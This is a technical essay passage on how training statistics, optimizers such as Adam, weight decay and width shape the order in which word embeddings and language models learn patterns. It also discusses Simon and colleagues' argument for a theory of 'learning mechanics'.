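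The two models learn from different statistics, and a small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose every word is a noun or a verb ($g=\pm1$) and belongs to one of two topics ($t=\pm1$). Nouns and verbs tend to alternate, while the topic stays the same throughout a passage. For two words $h$ positions apart, let the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence be

$$r_{ij}(h) = \left(1+(-0.5)^h\,g_ig_j\right)\left(1+0.2\,t_it_j\right).$$

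Suppose two models train on the same text and learn stronger patterns first. One counts only the next word. The grammatical pattern then has strength 0.5 and the topic pattern 0.2, so this model learns grammar first. The other counts all words up to ten positions apart. The grammatical effects then alternate in sign and average only 0.03, while the topic effect is still 0.2, so this model learns topics first.

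Papadimitriou and Prince provide some evidence for this explanation. "Car" and "truck" are similar, because one can often replace the other, while "car" and "road" are related but not interchangeable. The embeddings of Pythia-12B correlated at 0.56 with similarity ratings and only 0.21 with relatedness ratings. For GloVe, which learns from co-occurrence within a wider window, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Predicting the next word therefore seems to favour similarity over relatedness. But these correlations were measured after training, so they don't show whether similarity or relatedness was learned first. A transformer can also represent topics in its later layers instead of its embeddings.

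The 2018 result may also have a different cause. Saphra and Lopez defined a passage's topic as the article it came from, out of 100 long Wikipedia articles. The LSTM had to combine evidence from many words to represent topic, whereas a part of speech depends mostly on the immediate context. They suggest that topic came late because the network gradually became better at remembering content words. The pattern was different in the embedding layer, the closest counterpart to word2vec, where the embeddings of the language model and the labelling networks were all very similar and became less so as training continued.

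The seemingly conflicting results are therefore compatible, but window size is still only a plausible explanation for the difference. None of these studies isolated its effect by training the same model on the same corpus and varying only the distance between the words it learns from.

### Adam

Most language models, including Pythia, are trained with Adam or a close variant instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still change by a full-sized step. This weakens the mechanism behind stepwise learning, in which small weights grow slowly because their gradients are small.

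The order reverses in an extreme case where each mode has its own pair of weights, which start near zero and grow by a fixed amount $\eta$ per step. A mode of strength $s$ is complete when both weights reach $\sqrt s$, which takes $\sqrt s/\eta$ steps. Modes of strength 4, 1 and 0.5 therefore take $2/\eta$, $1/\eta$ and about $0.7/\eta$ steps, so the strongest finishes last. In real networks, a single weight usually contributes to many modes, and the strongest ones may still determine which way it moves. But the calculation shows that gradient flow's order isn't guaranteed, and an idealized version of the optimizer Muon removed that order for linear attention.

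Pythia and the models that Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, still progress broadly from simple to complex. Neither result tests whether a mode's waiting time is proportional to $1/\lambda$. Simon and colleagues list as an open question why Adam and Muon work better than plain gradient descent for large language models.

A training experiment by He and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the two rules. They trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. When that rate was multiplied by 0.25, 1 and 4, a typical direction in the readout peaked at steps 128, 64 and 32, during the warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising. If the rate rose linearly from zero, the total distance that training can cover grows as the square of the number of steps. In a two-layer linear network under gradient flow,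 the growth rate of a mode is proportional to the square root of the readout's learning rate, so a sixteenfold increase in that learning rate should halve the time to the peak. If each weight moves a fixed distance per step, the same increase should cut the time to a quarter, which matches the experiment. This is only suggestive, because the early checkpoints were a factor of two apart and they trained each model once. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another, so the timing had little effect on how good the models became.

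### Initial weights, weight decay and width

The theory assumes initial weights so small that training erases almost all trace of them. Violating this assumption does little harm in QWEM, since Karkada and colleagues saw good agreement even with word2vec's larger initial weights. Large models violate it more seriously. Papadimitriou and Prince split the 1,000 most common words into ten groups and compared their arrangement before and after training. Only the 100 most common words had lost all resemblance to their random starting arrangement. The embeddings did become organized, but a theory that ignores their starting point can't predict their exact positions.

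Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, should make the steps clearer. With a decay of strength $\mu$, the equation for a balanced two-layer network becomes

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-\mu-u).$$

Each mode now behaves as if its strength were $s-\mu$, and modes weaker than $\mu$ never appear. With $\mu=0.25$, strengths of 4 and 0.5 give growth rates in a ratio of 15 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 without decay. Simon and colleagues cite research in which penalties on large weights, greater depth and noisier gradients each strengthened the tendency to learn some components before others. Wang and colleagues saw their two stages when training with weight decay, but they didn't train a model without it for comparison. The equation describes gradient flow with a penalty added to the loss, whereas AdamW applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradients.

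The effect of width depends on how the network is scaled as it widens. Under the scaling that keeps activations at a stable size when training begins, an infinitely wide network is lazy, so it has no steps in which new features emerge. Dividing the output by a further factor of the square root of the width restores feature learning by making the weights move more. Simon and colleagues report that such networks often learn in steps if their initial weights are even smaller. A related set of rules, called μP, also adjusts the learning rate. In transformers trained on a small Wikipedia dataset, μP kept the best learning rate nearly constant across widths.

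For language models, the best evidence about size comes from Pythia. The readout reorganized during the same range of training steps in models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, which suggests that the early burst of change isn't limited to small models. This comparison isn't a controlled test of width, because the models also differ in depth. The readout also developed differently across the models. Nearly all the directions in the largest model's readout persisted once they had formed, while the smaller two had a mixture of early, lasting and late ones.

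### The case for solvable models

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are pieces of a future science, which they call learning mechanics. Solvable models are one of their five reasons for optimism. The second is that networks often become simpler to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity. The third is that some overall quantities follow simple laws, such as the steady fall in loss as models and datasets grow. The fourth is that theory has begun to separate the effects of settings that engineers choose by trial and error, as with μP. The fifth is that networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations. They also point out that researchers know the equations of training and can record every weight.

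They answer five objections, which they phrase themselves, so a committed critic might put them more forcefully. The first is that researchers have tried for decades, and "if there was a theory, we would have already found it". They reply that large models are recent, have produced new regularities to explain, and have attracted people from other fields. Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. They expect human experts to remain involved for some time and argue that safety requires a theory people can follow.

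A third objection is that a theory of individual weights is too detailed to explain how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues compare the study of networks to physics, biology and psychology, and assign their own theory to physics. This division is reasonable, but in making it they concede that learning mechanics alone won't explain a chatbot's behaviour.

The other two objections apply directly to word2vec. One is that solvable models are so primitive that understanding large ones from first principles is "too heavy a lift". Simon and colleagues agree that it will take a long time, and defend partial theories of small components in the meantime. μP supports their position, since engineers can use it without a complete theory of the transformer. The theory of word embeddings hasn't yet produced a comparable tool for training large models.

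The final objection is "We don't need a theory of deep learning, we need a theory of data." They reply that both are necessary. In minimal language models, however, most of the predictive success comes from the data. Factorizing the co-occurrence table produces the circles, maps and hierarchies without any training.

### The same data or the same way of learning?

This raises a serious doubt about the evidence from geometry. Gemma and a factorized co-occurrence table both arrange the months in a circle, but perhaps only because both reflect the same seasonal patterns in English. Two systems can learn in very different ways and still reach the same result. In the earlier comparison, the one-layer and two-layer networks both learned every mode completely, so the final result did not show which one had learned in steps.

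Simon and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest that similar representations may ultimately come from structure that the data share, and they welcome this possibility because studying networks would then be a way of studying language. They also warn that how similar networks appear depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Still, training on the same text doesn't guarantee the same vectors. Factorizing $M^\star$ gave very different analogy scores from factorizing raw PMI on the same Wikipedia corpus. A model's loss determines which table of statistics it approximates, and its size determines how many modes it keeps. A detailed match in geometry can therefore show that a linear model has the right statistics. The circle of months is weaker evidence of this, because any table in which co-occurrence depends only on the interval between months has the same wave-shaped eigenvectors.

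Evidence about learning has to come from measurements made during training, and the checkpoint studies provide only some of it. A stricter test would compute the modes of the co-occurrence or next-token statistics of Pythia's training text, measure how strongly each mode appears in the embeddings at every checkpoint, and compare when the mode appears with the time predicted from its eigenvalue.

Even a good match could have another cause, since other kinds of learner also tend to find strong patterns easy. A more convincing test would be to change the training and predict the result. For instance, giving rare examples more weight should make the model learn their modes earlier, by a calculable amount, without changing the text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis have confirmed the direction of this effect in a small image network. If it also appeared in a language model, with the predicted timing, shared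 data alone could not explain it.
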